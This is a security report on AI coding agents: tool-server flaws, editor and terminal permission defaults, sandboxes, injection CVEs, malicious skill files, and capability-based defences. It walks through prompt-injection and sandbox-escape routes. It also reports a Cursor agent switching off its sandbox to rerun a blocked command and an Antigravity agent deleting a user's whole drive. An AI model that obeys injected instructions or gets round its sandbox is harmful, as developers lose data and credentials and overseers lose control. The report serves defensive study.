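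The maintainers are right that the function exists to start programs. A user who types a command into their own settings gains no new privileges, but an application that lets a stranger supply the command creates a vulnerability. The Model Context Protocol security policy makes a similar distinction between the risk of running a malicious local server, which falls on whoever runs it, and injection bugs in the official software development kits, which it treats as vulnerabilities.

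OX nevertheless has a good case for a safer default, since many teams made the same mistake and a warning in the kit would have reached all of them. The details of that default would matter. Flowise, a tool for building agents, already allowed only certain commands, but OX used one of them to get past the restriction. A list of complete commands, fixed by the developer, would be harder to abuse than a list of program names.

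### How common are flawed servers?

OX counted more than 150 million downloads and 7,000 publicly accessible servers, and put the number of vulnerable instances at up to 200,000, but its announcement gives neither a sample nor a method for the last figure. A downloaded kit is exposed only if the application built with it passes outside input to the launch command, so the download count is a poor guide to the number of vulnerable systems.

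Two of OX's smaller counts are easier to interpret. OX submitted a harmless test entry, standing in for a malicious server, to 11 registries (catalogues where users look for servers), and 9 accepted it. This measures how well the registries screen submissions, not how many malicious servers they already list. OX also used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, to find over 915 reachable copies of LangFlow, an agent-building tool owned by IBM. Neither figure gives the share of MCP servers that are flawed. OX, like Koi and Invariant Labs, sells protection against the problem it describes.

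### How taxonomies divide the threats

Invariant Labs names attacks by the attacker's method, such as poisoning a tool description or changing it later. These names help explain an attack, but a security team also needs to know what to repair.

The Coalition for Secure AI sorts threats by the control that failed, with categories that include authentication, access control, input validation, the boundary between input and instructions, integrity checks, and network isolation. Under this scheme, the MCP Inspector flaw is mainly a failure of authentication, the mcp-remote flaw a failure of input validation, and the Postmark package a failure of integrity checking. The GitHub leak belongs in at least two categories, because the model followed instructions in a stranger's text and the token gave it access to private repositories. Fixing either problem would have prevented the leak, but a company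 that classifies it only as prompt injection may overlook the token, which is much easier to fix.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, is drafting a top ten for MCP. The vendor MCP Playground reports that the list was in beta, with its next major revision planned for October 2026. OWASP has renamed the prompt injection entry "Intent Flow Subversion", which emphasizes the effect on the agent's actions rather than the injected text. The list's categories may change again, so incident counts based on the draft may not be comparable with later ones.

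### What the July 2026 authorization changes fix

The July revision of MCP tightened the way a client gets permission to use a remote server. In the usual process, the client sends the user to an authorization server, which checks the login and returns a short-lived code. The client exchanges this code for an access token. The Model Context Protocol changelog lists three main changes:

- **Issuer validation.** A client may deal with several authorization servers, one of which could be malicious. In a mix-up attack, the client loses track of which one issued a code and hands an honest server's code to the attacker. Authorization servers should now include their identity with the code, and the client must compare it with the one it recorded before exchanging the code.
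- **Credentials bound to their issuer.** When an application registers with an authorization server, it receives credentials that identify the application. It must now store them under that server's identity and never use them with another. If a tool server switches to a different authorization server, the application has to register again.
- **Client metadata documents.** Applications used to register separately with each authorization server, often automatically. The revision deprecates automatic registration in favour of a document that the application publishes at a web address, which also serves as its identifier. The older method still works for authorization servers that don't support the documents.

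The first change leaves a gap because the authorization server "should" send its identity but does not have to, and the client "must" check the identity only if it is present. According to MCP Playground, most custom clients do not yet perform the check. Still, the Model Context Protocol maintainers had good reason to work on authorization, since they report that developers spend most of their integration time on it.

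These changes help ensure that authorization codes and credentials go to the right party, but they don't restrict what an agent does with a token the user meant to grant. In the GitHub demonstration, the user had connected a genuine server to their own account, so the leak would still have worked under the new rules. The fake Postmark server would also still have worked, because it misused access that its users had given it. Issuer validation would not have stopped the mcp-remote attack either, because that attack took effect before the authorization server returned any authorization code.

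The revision does not make tool descriptions more trustworthy. It requires servers to state how long a client may keep a copy of the tool list, and clients can subscribe to notices that the list has changed. Both features help honest servers keep clients up to date, but a malicious server can change a description without sending a notice. To detect changes reliably, the host has to compare the descriptions itself.

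The Model Context Protocol's maintainers have assigned some of the remaining problems to groups other than its security group. According to the security group's page, the registry and server-description groups are responsible for work on the origin and identity of servers, and the transports group is responsible for isolating local servers. Another group shares the work on labels that would mark tools and data as trusted or sensitive.

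### The same server in three places

The risk from a server also depends on where it runs. The GitHub server from the demonstration, for example, can run as a local process on a developer's laptop, with access to the developer's files and saved logins, and it often holds a personal token that covers many repositories. A counterfeit version could copy private keys from the disk, and the genuine one could leak private code if the agent read a malicious issue. The developer may not have chosen the server, since a project folder can contain its own list of servers for the host to start.

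A remote runner is a temporary machine that works on one repository, so a counterfeit server there could access only the project copy and any secrets the owner had supplied. Deleting the machine also removes the server. If the server's token covers only that repository, an injected instruction could not use the server to reach the developer's other projects. But if the owner copies a personal token to the runner, the GitHub account is as exposed as it was on the laptop. Network limits may not help, because some, including the firewall around Copilot's cloud agent, do not cover tool servers.

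A browser-only agent normally can't start a local server, so it connects to a remote one, and the main risk is to accounts. Limiting the server's token is less effective here than on the runner, because the browser may already be signed in to GitHub as the user. The agent may then be able to open a private repository in a tab even if it can't read it through the server. Some web pages can also offer tools directly to the agent, so a site can supply new tool descriptions without the user installing anything.

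## What can an agent in a code editor reach?

Even with no tool server connected, an editor agent can by default access whatever the developer's own account can. Vendors restrict this access with approval prompts, file tools limited to the folder open in the editor (the workspace), and, increasingly, sandboxes for terminal commands. Each of these measures covers only some of the agent's tools.

Editors act automatically on certain project files, such as settings and lists of build tasks, so an agent that can write those files may in effect be able to run programs.

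### What the defaults allow

The table shows what six products allow by default. The entries for Windsurf, Cline and Copilot in JetBrains come from tests published in September 2025, so the defaults may have changed since.

| Product | File tools | Terminal commands | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Read files inside and outside the project; edit project files, but ask before changing configuration files | Run in a sandbox where possible; a classifier reviews most others | Late 2026 |
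| Copilot in VS Code | Edit project files, often without asking | Common read-only commands run at once; risky ones need approval | November 2026 |
| Copilot in JetBrains editors | Read and edit anything the developer's account can open | Need approval | September 2025 |
| Google Antigravity | Read and edit files in the project | Depends on the policy the user picks at set-up | Undated |
| Windsurf | Limited to the project | Need approval, unless the user turns on automatic approval | September 2025 |
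| Cline | Read and edit anything the developer's account can open | Need approval, unless the user turns on automatic approval | September 2025 |

Cursor made a mode called Auto-review its recommended default in version 3.6, on 29 May 2026. In this mode, according to Cursor's *Run Modes*, a shell command runs at once if it is on the user's list of approved actions. Otherwise it runs in the sandbox if it can work within the sandbox's limits. If it can't, a classifier (here, a small language model that judges whether a call is safe) decides whether to let it through. Cursor acknowledges that the classifier sometimes allows unsafe calls and blocks safe ones.

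By default, Cursor's sandbox also lets commands connect only to a list of network addresses. Most of these are sites that distribute software, and they include github.com, where anyone can open an account. The list therefore reduces the number of places an agent could send data to, but doesn't rule out exfiltration.

Reading is less restricted, and Cursor's agent can open files outside the project without asking. A freelancer's agent working on one client's code can therefore read another client's. Version 3.23, on 1 October 2026, added a setting that makes the agent ask first, but users have to turn it on. Edits to project files go straight to disk. Cursor's *Agent Security* warns that if a developer's program reloads whenever a file changes, the agent's new code may run before anyone has reviewed it.

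In VS Code, Copilot starts at a level called Manual permissions. Despite the name, common read-only commands run automatically, while commands such as `rm`, which deletes files, need approval, according to VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions*. A read-only command can still do harm, since an attacker who wants a private key only needs the agent to read it. VS Code also offers a sandbox for terminal commands, which in November 2026 was still in preview on macOS and Linux and experimental on Windows. Sandboxed commands can still reach the internet unless the user blocks it.

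VS Code can also run Claude and Codex in place of Copilot's agent, each with its own permission modes. According to VS Code's documentation, these two agents cannot enforce the controls a company sets centrally for Copilot. When those controls apply, the editor disables both agents unless an administrator allows them.

Users of Antigravity, Google's agentic code editor, choose during set-up when the agent must ask for review. According to *Google Antigravity*, a third-party guide, the agent asks before running terminal commands under the recommended policy, but never asks under the policy called agent-driven development. A separate setting controls access to files outside the project.

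### A limit on one tool need not bind another

A workspace boundary is usually a check inside the editor's file tool. When the model asks to edit a file, the tool compares the file's location with the project folder. If the file is outside that folder, the tool refuses or asks the user for approval. The terminal tool has no such check, so an agent can often use a command to edit a file that it can't edit with the file tool, unless a sandbox blocks the command or the user must approve it.

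*Cuckoo Attack* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared nine combinations of agent and editor in September 2025. Four, including Cursor and Cline, had no workspace boundary, so their file tools could reach everything the user could. The other five, including Windsurf, restricted their file tools to the project. Copilot was restricted in VS Code but not in JetBrains editors, so a developer who switched editors could lose the boundary without noticing. The boundary made little difference to the researchers' attack, because the agent could write the targeted file through the terminal in all nine combinations.

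Cursor has since added a protection that stops the agent from automatically creating, changing or deleting files outside the project. VS Code now asks for approval when it detects that a terminal command would write outside the project, but this detection is limited, and VS Code describes automatic approval of commands as "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary".

Copilot gained new controls in JetBrains editors in the summer of 2026. On 14 July, GitHub (2026) added local sandboxing as a public preview. On 18 August, GitHub (2026) gave administrators central control over plugins, tool servers and permission modes. On 8 September, GitHub (2026) previewed sandbox policies that a company can set for all its developers. These policies cover access to files, the network and the macOS Keychain, which stores passwords. Developers cannot override them, and a diagnostic tool shows whether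 they have taken effect on a given machine.

In JetBrains, Copilot's sandbox settings appear only if the organisation has enabled preview features or set a policy that turns the sandbox on or off, so these additions do not give every user a workspace boundary.

GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings* says that, by default, sandboxed commands in the Copilot app and Copilot CLI can write to the project, connect to the internet and use the developer's Git login. In the CLI, a command receives a placeholder instead of the real Git token, and a separate program inserts the token when the request goes to the right site. This stops a malicious command from stealing the token, but the command can still use it to push code.

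A sandbox may restrict the agent's terminal but not its file tools, the reverse of the gap in workspace boundaries. According to VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, the agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files run outside the sandbox and rely on the editor's own permission checks. A company that wants to keep the agent out of a folder has to restrict both the terminal and the file tools.

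Tight limits can also get in the way of ordinary work. On Google's developer forum, svenknobloch reported in *Allowlist for non-workspace file access in strict mode* that Antigravity's strict mode stopped the agent from building Rust programs, because Rust's tools keep some of their files outside the project. Another user, in *"Agent Non-Workspace File Access" needed for the agent to work*, could not get Antigravity to recognise folders already in the workspace, so they gave the agent access to the whole computer, while calling this "a massive security risk". Two forum posts are too few to show how common such problems are, but these cases illustrate why a finer control, such as Cursor's list of outside folders the agent may read, may protect people better than an all-or-nothing switch.

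### Damage without an attacker

An agent with too much access can do serious damage by mistake. In late 2025, a user of Antigravity reported that its agent had deleted the contents of his D: drive while he was building a small application. By his own account, he had asked it to clear the project's cache, which holds temporary files, but it ran the delete command on the whole drive. He said he was using Turbo mode, which lets the agent run terminal commands without asking for approval.

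This was possible because the terminal ran with the user's right to delete anything on the drive, and Turbo mode had removed the prompt where he could have seen the wrong path. A boundary on the file tool would have made no difference, because the agent used the terminal. Version control, which stores earlier versions of files, would have helped only if a copy existed outside that drive.

Antigravity now has a terminal sandbox that confines commands to the project folder. BestHub's *How Google Antigravity's New Terminal Sandbox Stops AI Agents from Deleting Files* described it as working on macOS, with Linux support planned, so at that stage it would not have protected a Windows drive. Cursor's protection against automatic deletion also covers deletion through the terminal. VS Code's default rules require approval for `rm`, but the "Allow all" level skips that approval.

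None of these sandboxes protects the project itself, because the agent must be able to change it. A mistaken command can still delete a day's unsaved work in the project folder, and the developer may struggle to see what the command changed. VS Code's list of changes for review includes only those made with supported editing tools, so VS Code's *Review and revert agent changes* advises checking separately for changes made by commands and scripts.

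### Files that the editor acts on

A code editor does more with a project than display its text. It reads several kinds of file and acts on what they contain:

- **Settings files** can name the program that the editor uses for a routine job, such as checking code for errors.
- **Task files** hold commands for building, testing or starting the project.
- **Tool-server configuration** holds the command that starts each local tool server.
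- **Rule files** hold standing instructions for the agent, such as which coding style to follow.

The first three can cause a program to run. Suppose an agent may edit any file in the project but needs approval to run a command. If it changes the program named in a settings file, the editor may later run that program without asking for approval. These features were reasonably safe when only the developer could edit the files, but became dangerous once a model that reads strangers' text could edit them too.

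Rule files, by contrast, influence the model but do not run anything themselves. An injected instruction in a web page normally affects only the conversation in which the agent reads it. If the agent copies the instruction into a rule file, the host may give it to the model in every later session. A downloaded project can also contain a malicious rule file. Developers cannot rely on rule files as a defence, because the model may not follow a rule that tells it to leave certain files alone.

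#### The 2025 vulnerabilities

Researchers found this weakness in many editors during 2025. One of the first widely noticed cases was a flaw in Cursor that let an attacker run commands through the editor's tool-server configuration. It is listed in the public CVE catalogue of flaws as CVE-2025-54135. Liu and colleagues report that another researcher notified Cursor on 7 July and that the flaw became public on 1 August, with a severity score of 8.6 out of 10.

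In December 2025, the security researcher Ari Marzouk published more than 30 vulnerabilities under the name IDEsaster. The Hacker News (2025) reported that 24 of them had CVE numbers and that they affected Cursor, Windsurf, Copilot, Cline, Zed and other products. Marzouk said he had found attacks that worked on every AI editor he tested. In each attack, injected text led the agent to use a tool that needed no approval, and an ordinary editor feature then caused the damage. The table groups the main examples by feature.

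| What the agent wrote | What the editor then did | Products |
|---|---|---|
| A data file that refers to an outside web address | Contacted the address and leaked private data in the process | Cursor (CVE-2025-49150), Roo Code (CVE-2025-53097), JetBrains Junie (CVE-2025-58335), Copilot, Kiro, Claude Code |
| A settings file that names a program | Ran the attacker's program | Copilot (CVE-2025-53773), Cursor (CVE-2025-54130), Roo Code (CVE-2025-53536), Zed (CVE-2025-55012), Claude Code |
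| A workspace file that overrides other settings | Ran the attacker's program | Copilot (CVE-2025-64660), Cursor (CVE-2025-61590), Roo Code (CVE-2025-58372) |

The attacks that ran a program required an agent that could write files without approval. This was the default for files inside the project, so the developer did not have to misconfigure anything. Restricting the agent to the workspace would not have helped, because many of the files used in these attacks are inside the project.

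The Hacker News also described flaws in Antigravity disclosed around the same time. In one, a malicious web page could get the agent to collect passwords and code from the editor and send them out through its browser. In another, a malicious project that the user had trusted could leave behind code that ran every time Antigravity started.

#### How an attack can outlast the conversation

Liu and colleagues copied a genuine tool server's project, added a malicious instruction to its installation guide, and asked agents to install the server. The agent edited the configuration file, as a developer would expect, but included the attacker's command along with the proper one. The attacker's command then ran each time the editor started the server, without the agent's involvement.

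The attack worked in eight of the nine combinations. The exception was Cursor, which the researchers thought was blocking one way of joining commands together but was still open to attack through other configuration files. With the strictest settings, the attack on Copilot in VS Code needed a single approval. Cline required up to four, only one of which concerned the malicious change. These demonstrations do not show how often the attack would work.

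The researchers also surveyed 124 users of AI editors. About 80% had let an agent set up a development environment from a project's instructions, or were willing to, and 73% said the same of editor settings. The sample came from developer communities and academic forums and may not represent developers in general, but the results suggest that many users would consider it normal for an agent to edit a configuration file.

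Developers often share these files through the project's repository. If an agent adds a malicious command to a task file and a developer commits it, everyone who later downloads the project and runs the task will also run the command on their own computer.

#### What the vendors changed

The vendors' main response was to separate sensitive files from ordinary ones. GitHub (2025) announced in September that Copilot's agent mode in VS Code would ask for confirmation before changing certain files, and let users choose which ones. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes several exploits that a GitHub researcher found in agent mode and that GitHub fixed with the VS Code team. Cursor asks before its agent edits configuration files, and its sandbox protects several of them from terminal commands. Anthropic dealt with the IDEsaster findings about Claude Code by adding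 a security warning.

VS Code's confirmation prompt covers supported editing tools, but the documentation warns that it does not guarantee protection against changes made by terminal commands. Some permission levels that skip other prompts also skip this one.

VS Code also has a folder trust feature, which blocks tasks and agents in a project until the user trusts the project. That decision covers the whole project, and tool servers listed in it can then start without a separate prompt. According to Cursor's documentation, the same feature is off by default in Cursor.

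An editor can protect a fixed list of sensitive files, but it can't protect every file that might run. Zed, which makes a code editor of the same name, points out that an agent confined to a sandbox could add a malicious script to a project's build process. The developer would then run the script outside the sandbox when building the program. No vendor can fully prevent this, because a coding agent's job is to write code that the developer will run. Developers can reduce the risk by reviewing changes before they build, or by building inside a container that holds no valuable keys.

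### Browsers built into coding tools

Several coding tools now include a browser so the agent can preview a website it is building or read a page. In October 2026, the security company Forever Security reported weaknesses in five of these tools. An ordinary browser enforces three rules: a web page cannot run commands on the computer, a local file cannot read the user's other files, and only the browser can write the address in the address bar. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*, the vendors had loosened their browsers' restrictions so the agent could preview local projects and see a tab's contents, and in each product one of the three rules failed.

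| Product | Rule that failed | What an attacker could do | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Pages cannot run commands | Start any program with the developer's rights | Patched on 1 October, three weeks after the report |
| Copilot | Only the browser writes the address | Show GitHub's address above a fake login form | Fixed on 13 October, before Forever filed a report |
| Claude Desktop | Local files cannot read other files | Read files anywhere on the disk, including keys | Declined Forever's report, but accepted one that another company filed the next day |
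| VS Code | Local files cannot read other files | The same | Declined the report; no fix by 29 October |
| Codex | Local files cannot read other files | The same | No reply to a July report; no fix by 29 October |

The file-reading attack starts with a malicious project. The developer asks the agent to set it up, the agent displays a link to a page in the project, and a single click on the link triggers the attack. On Forever's test machine, the page collected private keys and login tokens and sent them out. VS Code and Claude Desktop restricted local pages to the project folder but did not apply this restriction to background scripts that a page could start. Codex did not restrict local pages at all.

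Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports because the user had already agreed to trust the project folder. Forever disputes that this agreement offers any real protection. By 29 October, Help Net Security counted only VS Code and Codex as still vulnerable, which implies that Anthropic had fixed the vulnerability in Claude Desktop.

The attack on Cursor required the developer to approve a command that the agent had taken from a web page. In Forever's test, Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, but the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page told it to. According to its documentation, Cursor lets an agent rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox after a review, because legitimate commands sometimes need more access. The same exception can let an injected command run outside the sandbox. The attack did not work every time, and its success depended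 on which model the agent used.

Developers who use VS Code or Codex can avoid the file-reading attack by opening unfamiliar local pages in an ordinary browser, where a page cannot read other files on the disk.

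## What can an agent in the terminal do to the machine?

Unless restricted, a terminal agent can do anything on the machine that the developer could do by typing commands. The two main restrictions are command rules and sandboxes. With command rules, the host checks the text of a command against a list before running it. With a sandbox, the operating system blocks certain file and network access while the command runs. Codex CLI turns its sandbox on by default, whereas Claude Code and Copilot CLI leave that to the user or the user's employer.

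### What a shell can reach

The agent's shell runs with all the rights of the developer's account. On a typical developer's laptop, its commands can reach:

- SSH keys, with which the agent could log in to any server that accepts the developer;
- cloud credentials, which the command-line tools of providers such as Amazon save in the developer's home folder;
- other projects, including those of other clients or employers;
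- package managers, which install software and often run a script from the package as they do so;
- the network, including office machines that nobody can reach from the internet.

Much of the possible damage is therefore to systems beyond the laptop. An agent with an administrator's cloud credentials could delete a company's production database, and one with a saved publishing token could release a new version of a package to everyone who uses it. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes running commands as the broadest kind of action a coding agent can take, and the one attackers most often steer it towards.

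An ordinary account can't read other users' files or change the operating system without an administrator's password. On a laptop with one user, that protects little of value, because the developer can reinstall the system but can't recall a leaked key. A command can also have lasting effects by adding a line to the shell's startup file, which runs every time the developer opens a terminal.

### Command rules

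A team that uses Claude Code might write these rules:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Bash(npm test)"],
    "ask": ["Bash(git push *)"],
    "deny": ["Bash(sudo *)", "Read(~/.ssh/**)"]
  }
}
```

The agent may run the project's tests without asking, but must ask before it publishes code with `git push`. It may not run commands as an administrator with `sudo` or use its file tool to open the folder of SSH keys. Anthropic notes that Claude Code, not the model, enforces these rules, so text that misleads the model can't change them. Deny rules apply in every permission mode, including the one that skips approval prompts.

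The weakness of such rules is that a command's wording may reveal little about its effect. For example, `npm test` runs whatever the project's configuration file defines as its tests. If the agent can edit that file, permission to run the tests is close to permission to run anything. Dev Leader's *The GitHub Copilot CLI Permission Model* (2026), a guide to version 1.0.114, makes a similar point about build and package scripts.

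A rule can also cover more than its author intended. Copilot CLI matches only the first subcommand of GitHub's command-line tool, so a developer who approves `gh pr` to let the agent open pull requests also lets it merge and close them.

Allow rules fail more safely than deny rules. The developer gets an unnecessary prompt if an allow rule doesn't match a harmless command, but a harmful command may run if a deny rule doesn't match it. Deny rules are hard to make complete because there are usually many ways to do the same thing. Dev Leader points out that a rule against `git push` doesn't stop a script or a tool server from publishing the code.

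Copilot CLI also searches commands for file paths and web addresses and checks them against the locations the user has approved. GitHub warns that these searches can miss paths and addresses. More generally, permission rules don't constrain what a shell command does once it is running, according to UT Austin slides on agent permissions.

### How a sandbox works

A sandbox limits what a command can do, regardless of how the command is worded. The host has the operating system start the command with fewer rights than the developer has, and any program the command starts inherits the same limits. If a test script tries to write to a forbidden folder, the operating system returns an error.

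On macOS, Claude Code and Codex both use Seatbelt, the system's built-in sandboxing framework. The host supplies a profile that lists what the command may do, and macOS checks each attempt to open a file or network connection against that profile.

On Linux, Codex and Claude Code both use bubblewrap, a program that gives a command its own view of the disk, in which some folders are writable and others are read-only or missing. Bubblewrap can also put the command in a separate network namespace, an isolated set of network connections that starts out empty. Codex adds seccomp, which blocks selected requests to the core of the operating system. Seccomp is optional in Claude Code, where it blocks a type of local connection that programs use to communicate with each other.

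Sandboxing agents has been harder on Windows. OpenAI rejected all the existing options and built its own sandbox. It wanted the first prototype to limit file writes and network access without needing an administrator's permission. According to Gadget Hacks, the design combines restricted tokens, which let a program run with fewer rights than its user, with lists of who may access each folder. Claude Code has no sandbox for native Windows, so users have to run it inside WSL2, a Linux environment that comes with Windows, to sandbox it. Copilot CLI's sandbox requires a compatible update of Windows 11.

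Cutting off the network entirely is fairly simple, but developers usually want commands to reach some sites. Claude Code uses a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that passes on network requests. Sandboxed commands have no other route out. The proxy checks each site's name against a list of permitted sites, which starts empty. Some programs, including most database clients, don't use the proxy and so can't connect even to permitted sites, which gives developers a reason to exempt them from the sandbox. On Windows, Copilot CLI's restrictions work only for programs that respect the proxy settings.

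Anthropic argues that file and network limits each depend on the other. Without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out the developer's SSH keys. Without file limits, it could change files to escape the sandbox and regain network access.

Suppose an agent installs a package with a malicious installation script while Claude Code's sandbox is on. The script can write to the project folder, because installing a package requires that. It can also read the user's SSH keys, because sandboxed commands can read nearly the whole disk by default. But it can't change the shell's startup file, and it can't send the keys to an attacker's server unless the user, or a classifier acting for the user, approves the address.

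Users can also hide particular credentials from sandboxed commands, but they have to name each file because Anthropic supplies no built-in list. Alternatively, a command can receive a placeholder instead of the real credential, as with Copilot CLI's Git token.

### The four products' defaults

The table gives the defaults for a session on the developer's own machine. The entries for Gemini CLI are older than the others and may have changed.

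| Product | Sandbox for commands | Files that commands can reach | Network for commands | Who approves actions | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Off | Anything the developer can reach | Open | A classifier on Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans | October 2026 |
| Codex CLI | On | Reads widely; writes to the project and temporary folders | Off | The user, when an action would exceed the sandbox's limits | June 2026 |
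| Gemini CLI | Off | Anything the developer can reach | Open | The user, before commands and edits | 2025 |
| Copilot CLI | Off | Anything the developer can reach, subject to checks on paths in the command | Open, subject to checks on addresses in the command | The user, except for actions that Copilot recognises as read-only | November 2026 |

Codex thus has the strictest defaults for commands, and it recommends starting in read-only mode in folders without version control. Users can loosen these limits. OpenAI's *Permissions* lists three built-in profiles, one of which, `:danger-full-access`, removes the local sandbox restrictions.

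Turning on a sandbox doesn't guarantee that it runs. If a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox. On an unsupported machine, Copilot CLI can start unsandboxed with a warning. Claude Code may also retry a failed command outside the sandbox, usually after the user or the classifier approves. Administrators can turn off these retries and prevent Claude Code from starting without its sandbox.

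### What a sandbox leaves uncovered

A terminal agent's sandbox, like VS Code's, may cover commands but not the agent's other tools. Claude Code's tools for editing files and fetching web pages run inside the host process and follow permission rules instead. Local tool servers have the developer's full access, and so do hooks, which are commands the host runs automatically at set moments. Copilot CLI's file tools check the sandbox policy themselves, but only on a best-effort basis, according to Dev Leader.

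The developer has to put the whole agent inside a boundary to cover all of these. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* compares several ways to do this. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, still a beta preview, applies Seatbelt or bubblewrap to the entire Claude Code process. A container encloses a full development environment. A virtual machine also has its own kernel, so it provides the strongest separation but takes the most work to set up. Anthropic considers the command sandbox alone insufficient for unattended work.

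As in code editors, trusted programs outside the sandbox may later act on what the agent wrote. Git, for example, can run scripts stored in the project whenever the developer saves a new version. Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to those scripts and to editor settings, and Codex makes the `.git` folder and its own configuration folders read-only. Neither tool blocks changes to the source code or the build script. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, July 2026) describes sandbox failures in which a component outside the sandbox read the agent's output.

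Permitted network destinations are also a risk. Anthropic warns about github.com, which is on Cursor's default allowlist. By default, Claude Code's proxy doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so it can't distinguish a download from an upload of private files. Anthropic also acknowledges that sandboxed code may be able to disguise its destination. For its own use of Codex, OpenAI allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

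### Skills and plugins as a supply chain

A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. A plugin is a package of extensions, which may include skills, tool servers and hooks. Either can come from a stranger, and the agent may act on it with the developer's permissions.

In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied the risk with Transurban, a toll-road company. Engineers there get skills from public catalogues, copied open-source projects and one another. Skills rarely go through the checks that companies apply to other software. They are also hard to scan, because the harmful part may be an instruction to run a command, written as an ordinary sentence.

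Some skills load without a separate installation. For instance, when a Copilot CLI user gives the agent access to another folder, the agent also loads any skills in that folder.

#### The skill-file experiment

Yang and colleagues took 471 Linux attack commands from a public library that security teams use for testing. They had each of six language models write a harmless-sounding description of every command, which produced 2,826 malicious skill files. Each file presented its command as a required set-up step and also contained legitimate skills.

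The researchers then asked two terminal agents, Gemini CLI and Alibaba's Qwen Code, to build a simple web app in a project that contained one of these files. Both agents ran with every action approved automatically and had two minutes to finish. Three language models judged the logs by majority vote, with fixed checks to catch invented evidence and misread refusals.

Across 5,629 completed runs, the attack succeeded in 95.5–96.1% of runs with Gemini CLI and 71.6–74.0% with Qwen Code, depending on the scoring. The success rate was almost the same regardless of which model had written the description. The agents explicitly recognised a danger in 1.99% of all runs. In most of the other failed attacks, the agent overlooked the planted step or mentioned it without committing to it. The two products differed most on commands designed to steal data, with success rates of 95.5% for Gemini CLI and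 38.5% for Qwen Code.

These figures probably overstate how often the commands ran, because an attack counted as successful if the agent said it would run the command. The researchers' request also told the agents to review their skills and carry out the necessary steps without asking, and automatic approval gave no one a chance to refuse. Yang and colleagues call their rates a lower bound because attackers could use more elaborate disguises, but that does not offset the generous definition of success. The figures for Qwen Code also depend more on the scoring method, since the three judges agreed on its runs no more often than chance would predict. The final labels did agree well with those of human reviewers.

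In this set-up, both agents usually accepted a skill's instructions as part of the job, but the results do not measure how often a developer would meet a malicious skill. Yang and colleagues cite a study of 98,380 skills from community catalogues that confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 630. They also cite industry research that found critical security flaws in 13.4% of the skills in one catalogue. The two figures measure different things, because a skill can have a serious flaw without being malicious.

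A plugin that was safe when installed may also change later. Pinning is meant to prevent this by tying the plugin to one exact version, so that someone can review an update before it takes effect. In September 2026, researchers reported the same pinning flaw in four products. The Information's *Same Flaw Found in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot* cited warnings that flaws in these agents pose an immediate risk to businesses.

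#### The Nx compromise

In August 2025, malware used the agents on developers' machines to help it find secrets. Attackers had published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript projects, on npm. When a developer installed one, a script searched the machine for login tokens, keys and cryptocurrency wallets. If the script found Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Amazon's Q, it started the agent with its permission checks switched off and told it to look for files that might contain secrets. The script then uploaded what it had collected to a public repository under the victim's GitHub account.

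The agents gave the attackers a flexible search tool that they didn't have to write. They gave the malware no new privileges, because the installation script already ran under the developer's account. The developers' approval settings gave little protection, because the malware started the agents with its own settings. Installing the package in a container without credentials would have left the script with much less to steal.

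### Are these agents operating systems without the protections?

Li and colleagues argue that a coding agent already does the work of an operating system. It shares the machine's resources among several activities, controls access to them through a fixed interface (the tool call) and keeps information between sessions. They conclude that it needs the kinds of protection an operating system has.

Li and colleagues compared agents with 116 mechanisms described in operating-system textbooks. Only 11 had an equivalent that worked the same way, 40 existed in a weaker or different form, and 65 were missing. Most of the missing mechanisms were protections, such as separate privilege levels, resource limits and logs that a program cannot alter.

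They then ran thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, covering 25 mechanisms that the documentation left unclear. The results matched the analysis for 16, refined it for 7 and changed the verdict for 2, from missing to present but weakly protected. The experiments confirmed that, as in code editors, a file change that the file tool blocks can still go through the shell. They also showed that sub-agents, to which an agent delegates parts of a task, inherit the main agent's permissions.

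Those results support the analysis, but the comparison is weaker for access control. An operating system checks a program's file and connection requests throughout its run, whereas an agent's host checks a command only before it starts. After that, the program deals directly with the real operating system, which still protects other users' files and its own core. The paper's claim that agents run "at ring 0", a processor's most privileged level, is therefore a metaphor. Running an agent in a sandbox restricts it further.

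A web browser would also meet the three criteria, because it runs many pages at once, controls what they can do and stores data between visits. This makes agents less unusual than Li and colleagues suggest, but it supports their practical case, since browser makers have built strong barriers between websites. The number of missing mechanisms, 65, does not measure risk, because some matter more to security than others, and the experiments tested whether protections held rather than how often attacks succeed.

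Inside the sandbox, a sub-agent that only needs to read untrusted text may have the same permissions as one that edits the code.

### CapScope: separate permissions for each sub-agent

CapScope, a design by Bouras and colleagues, gives each sub-agent only the permissions its part of the task requires. It replaces ambient authority with capabilities. Each capability is a pair Cap[*e*, φ], where *e* is the kind of action (reading, writing or running a command) and φ is a test that the arguments of the call must pass. For example, a capability might allow writing only to files in the `src` folder.

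The system works in three steps:

1. Before the agent reads any file contents, a separate model call receives the user's request and the names of the project's files. It proposes the permissions that the task needs. Ordinary code checks the proposal and fixes it as the upper limit for the whole task.
2. When the main agent delegates a subtask, it requests permissions for the sub-agent. CapScope grants a capability Cap[*e*, φ′] only if the upper limit contains some Cap[*e*, φ] that allows everything φ′ allows.
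3. Before every tool call, the host checks the permissions of the sub-agent that made it, and blocks the call if none of them covers it.

The host stores the permissions outside the model's context, so injected text can't edit them. It also checks each part of a compound command separately, so permission to run `pytest`, which runs Python tests, doesn't extend to a different command joined to it.

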